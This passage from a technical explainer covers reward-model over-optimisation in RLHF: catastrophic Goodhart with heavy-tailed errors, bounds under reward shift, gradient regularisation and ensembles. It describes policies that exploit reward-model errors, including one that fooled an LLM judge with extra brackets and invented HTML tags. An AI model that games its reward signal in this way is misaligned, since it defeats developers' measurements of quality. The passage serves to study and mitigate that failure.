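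The policy does this by very occasionally producing extremely overrated outputs. Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Making rewards above 1,000 occur 1% of the time adds at least 10 to the average reward and increases the KL divergence from the reference policy by about 0.15 nats. Making rewards above a million occur 0.001% of the time adds at least as much reward but increases the divergence by about 0.0003 nats. If the reference policy's reward had a standard normal distribution instead, the first change would increase the divergence by about 5,000 nats. With the heavy-tailed reward, the optimised policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time, so its true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

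A fairly small bound on each output's reward rules this out. If every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to $R\sqrt{2D}$ at a KL divergence of $D$. For $R=8$ and $D=0.0003$ nats, the gain is at most 0.2, whereas a bound of a million would still allow the gain of 10 in the example. Clipping bounds the rewards, and so does a norm budget if the inputs are bounded. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward, rather than to each output's reward, can make the problem worse, because once the average is high, the policy gains more from returning to the reference policy.

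Bounding rewards has a drawback when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues note that if developers clipped a trading agent's profits, it would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Current reward models may not need this protection. Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the distributions were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards under the larger model. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so more extreme errors may exist.

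Light tails don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, however. If the error $X$ is independent of true quality $V$, then $e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and the optimal policy improves quality as much as it would without error. But errors usually depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of quality. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with quality between $-1$ and 1 and is zero for all others. The highest learned rewards then go mostly to mediocre outputs with large errors, and the quality of the selected outputs approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.) Bounding the rewards does not remove this dependence, as the three-output example shows with rewards between 0 and 1.

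Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme rewards. It proves that, for a broad family of reward tails, the average reward can no longer grow without limit when the divergence is held fixed.

### Bounds under reward shift

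*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the difference between the objective developers measure and the one they want, which uses the true reward and the exact KL penalty. The bound has separate terms for the limited number of prompts and responses, the shift in distribution, and clipping.

For the shift, let $w$ be an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reward model's training distribution. Reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

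$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r-r^*]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(\hat r-r^*)]\big|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[(\hat r-r^*)^2]}.$$

The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution, which a norm bound could help limit. The first, the coverage coefficient, measures how much the shift can magnify that error.

For best-of-$n$ sampling from the training distribution, the coverage coefficient is $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, or about $\sqrt{n/2}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the training error is 0.1, the bound is 0.29 for $n=16$. It becomes vacuous at about $n=200$, where it reaches 1, and it is 7.9 for $n=12{,}500$.

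This bound requires the training distribution to cover everything the policy does. If the policy produces an output that had no chance of appearing in the training data, the coefficient is infinite. The Lipschitz inequality allows such outputs, but it requires the target to be smooth, which this bound does not.

The third term arises because developers often estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. They use the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities, and clip it at some threshold to reduce noise. Clipping introduces a bias that does not shrink with more data. Tang and colleagues show that their bound is smallest when developers clip a certain share of responses. With four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, this share is about 4.4% for 10,000 prompts and about 0.44% for a million. The theorem requires the threshold to be fixed in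 advance, so choosing it from the responses used to estimate the divergence is only a heuristic.

### When the reward depends on one hidden direction

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where the reward model has to learn the relevant feature. The true reward is a polynomial function of the input's component along one unknown direction, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. A network with one hidden layer first learns the direction, then fits its output weights with a penalty on their squared norm.

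The analysis measures the true reward that the policy loses, not the reward model's average error. Both training stages give more weight to high-reward examples, because the policy will visit those more often. The first stage needs a fairly high $\beta$, because if $\beta$ is too low, a few misleading high-reward examples can dominate before the network has found the right direction. Developers can lower $\beta$ afterwards.

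Lowering $\beta$ brings the policy closer to the best outputs but magnifies errors in the fit. If the true reward has a simple rounded peak, the part of the bound due to limited data is proportional to $\beta^{-1.375}n^{-1/4}$, apart from a coverage factor, so halving $\beta$ requires about 45 times as many examples to keep this part the same. More realistically, the weights come from an imperfect reward model, which may concentrate them on a small region where it overestimates the reward. If the network's features span 10 dimensions, halving $\beta$ can require up to 16,384 times as many examples.

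These are upper bounds, so real reward models may need far less data. The theory also assumes noisy measurements of the reward itself, whereas raters provide only comparisons.

### Steering the policy towards flat regions

A norm cap limits how steep the reward model can be anywhere. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and steers the policy away from places where the reward model is steep. The method penalises the squared length of the gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights. This favours policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly.

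Their argument for why flat regions are safer again depends on a smooth true reward. Suppose its Lipschitz constant is $L$, and a share $q$ of the policy's pairs of outputs lie within a distance $\rho$ of each other but have learned rewards that differ by more than $k$, where $k>L\rho$. The learned difference must be wrong for these pairs. The reward model's excess Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's outputs is therefore at least

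$$2q\,\big(\sigma(k)-\sigma(L\rho)\big)^2.$$

For $L=1$, $\rho=0.1$, $k=2$ and $q=10\%$, this is 0.025 nats. A reward model with a Lipschitz constant of at most 20 could not produce such pairs, but it also could not represent real differences that are steep.

In their main test with learned reward models, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 language models on instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained models won against reference answers, with each method's strength tuned separately.

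| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gain was larger when a small language model judged answers to school mathematics problems. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 1.9% without regularisation, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a similar run without regularisation, a smaller policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

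They also tested an indirect method that keeps the KL penalty but regularly resets the reference policy to the current one. In theory, the optimal policy after $i$ rounds is the same as with a single penalty of strength $\beta/i$, so the resets might just have weakened the penalty. To check, they trained with a range of fixed penalties and compared how gold reward varied with KL divergence, and none of the fixed penalties matched the resets.

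Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward model can be both flat and wrong, and that gradient regularisation could then encourage the policy to exploit it. Their theory also assumes continuous outputs, and they acknowledge that the true reward for a reasoning problem may not be smooth.

### Ensembles and fresh preference data

An ensemble of reward models can reveal some errors that a single model's score would not. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

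Suppose the five models score one output 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, and all five give another output 1.3. The first output has the higher mean, 1.44 to 1.3. The second has the higher minimum, 1.3 to 0.9, and the higher mean minus half the variance, 1.3 to 1.13. Using either of these last two quantities as the reward therefore discourages the policy from exploiting a single model's mistake.

With best-of-$n$ sampling, all three rules raised the final gold reward over that of a single reward model, by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Because best-of-$n$ sampling ignores the scale of rewards, these gains must come from better rankings. With PPO, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably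 lowered performance.

However, an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. Models trained on the same comparisons learn from the same raters' mistakes, and if they have the same architecture, they also share much of its approximation error. Dai and colleagues warn that all members may make the same errors on outputs unlike the training data. Their method avoids relying on scores for such outputs by giving the lowest possible value to any token that the training data does not support.

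Fresh comparisons of the policy's own outputs can expose shared errors, and they also improve coverage. If half of the new training distribution comes from the current policy, no output is more than twice as likely under the policy as under that distribution. The coverage coefficient is then at most $\sqrt2\approx1.4$, compared with 10 for best-of-200 sampling without fresh data. The developers have to retrain the reward model and keep its average error low on the new distribution.

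The improvement from retraining a reward model lasts only until the policy changes again. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. Ensembles need more computation but no new labels, so developers could use one to choose which of the policy's outputs to send to raters. This would still miss outputs that every member overrates, so some of the new comparisons should come from a random sample.
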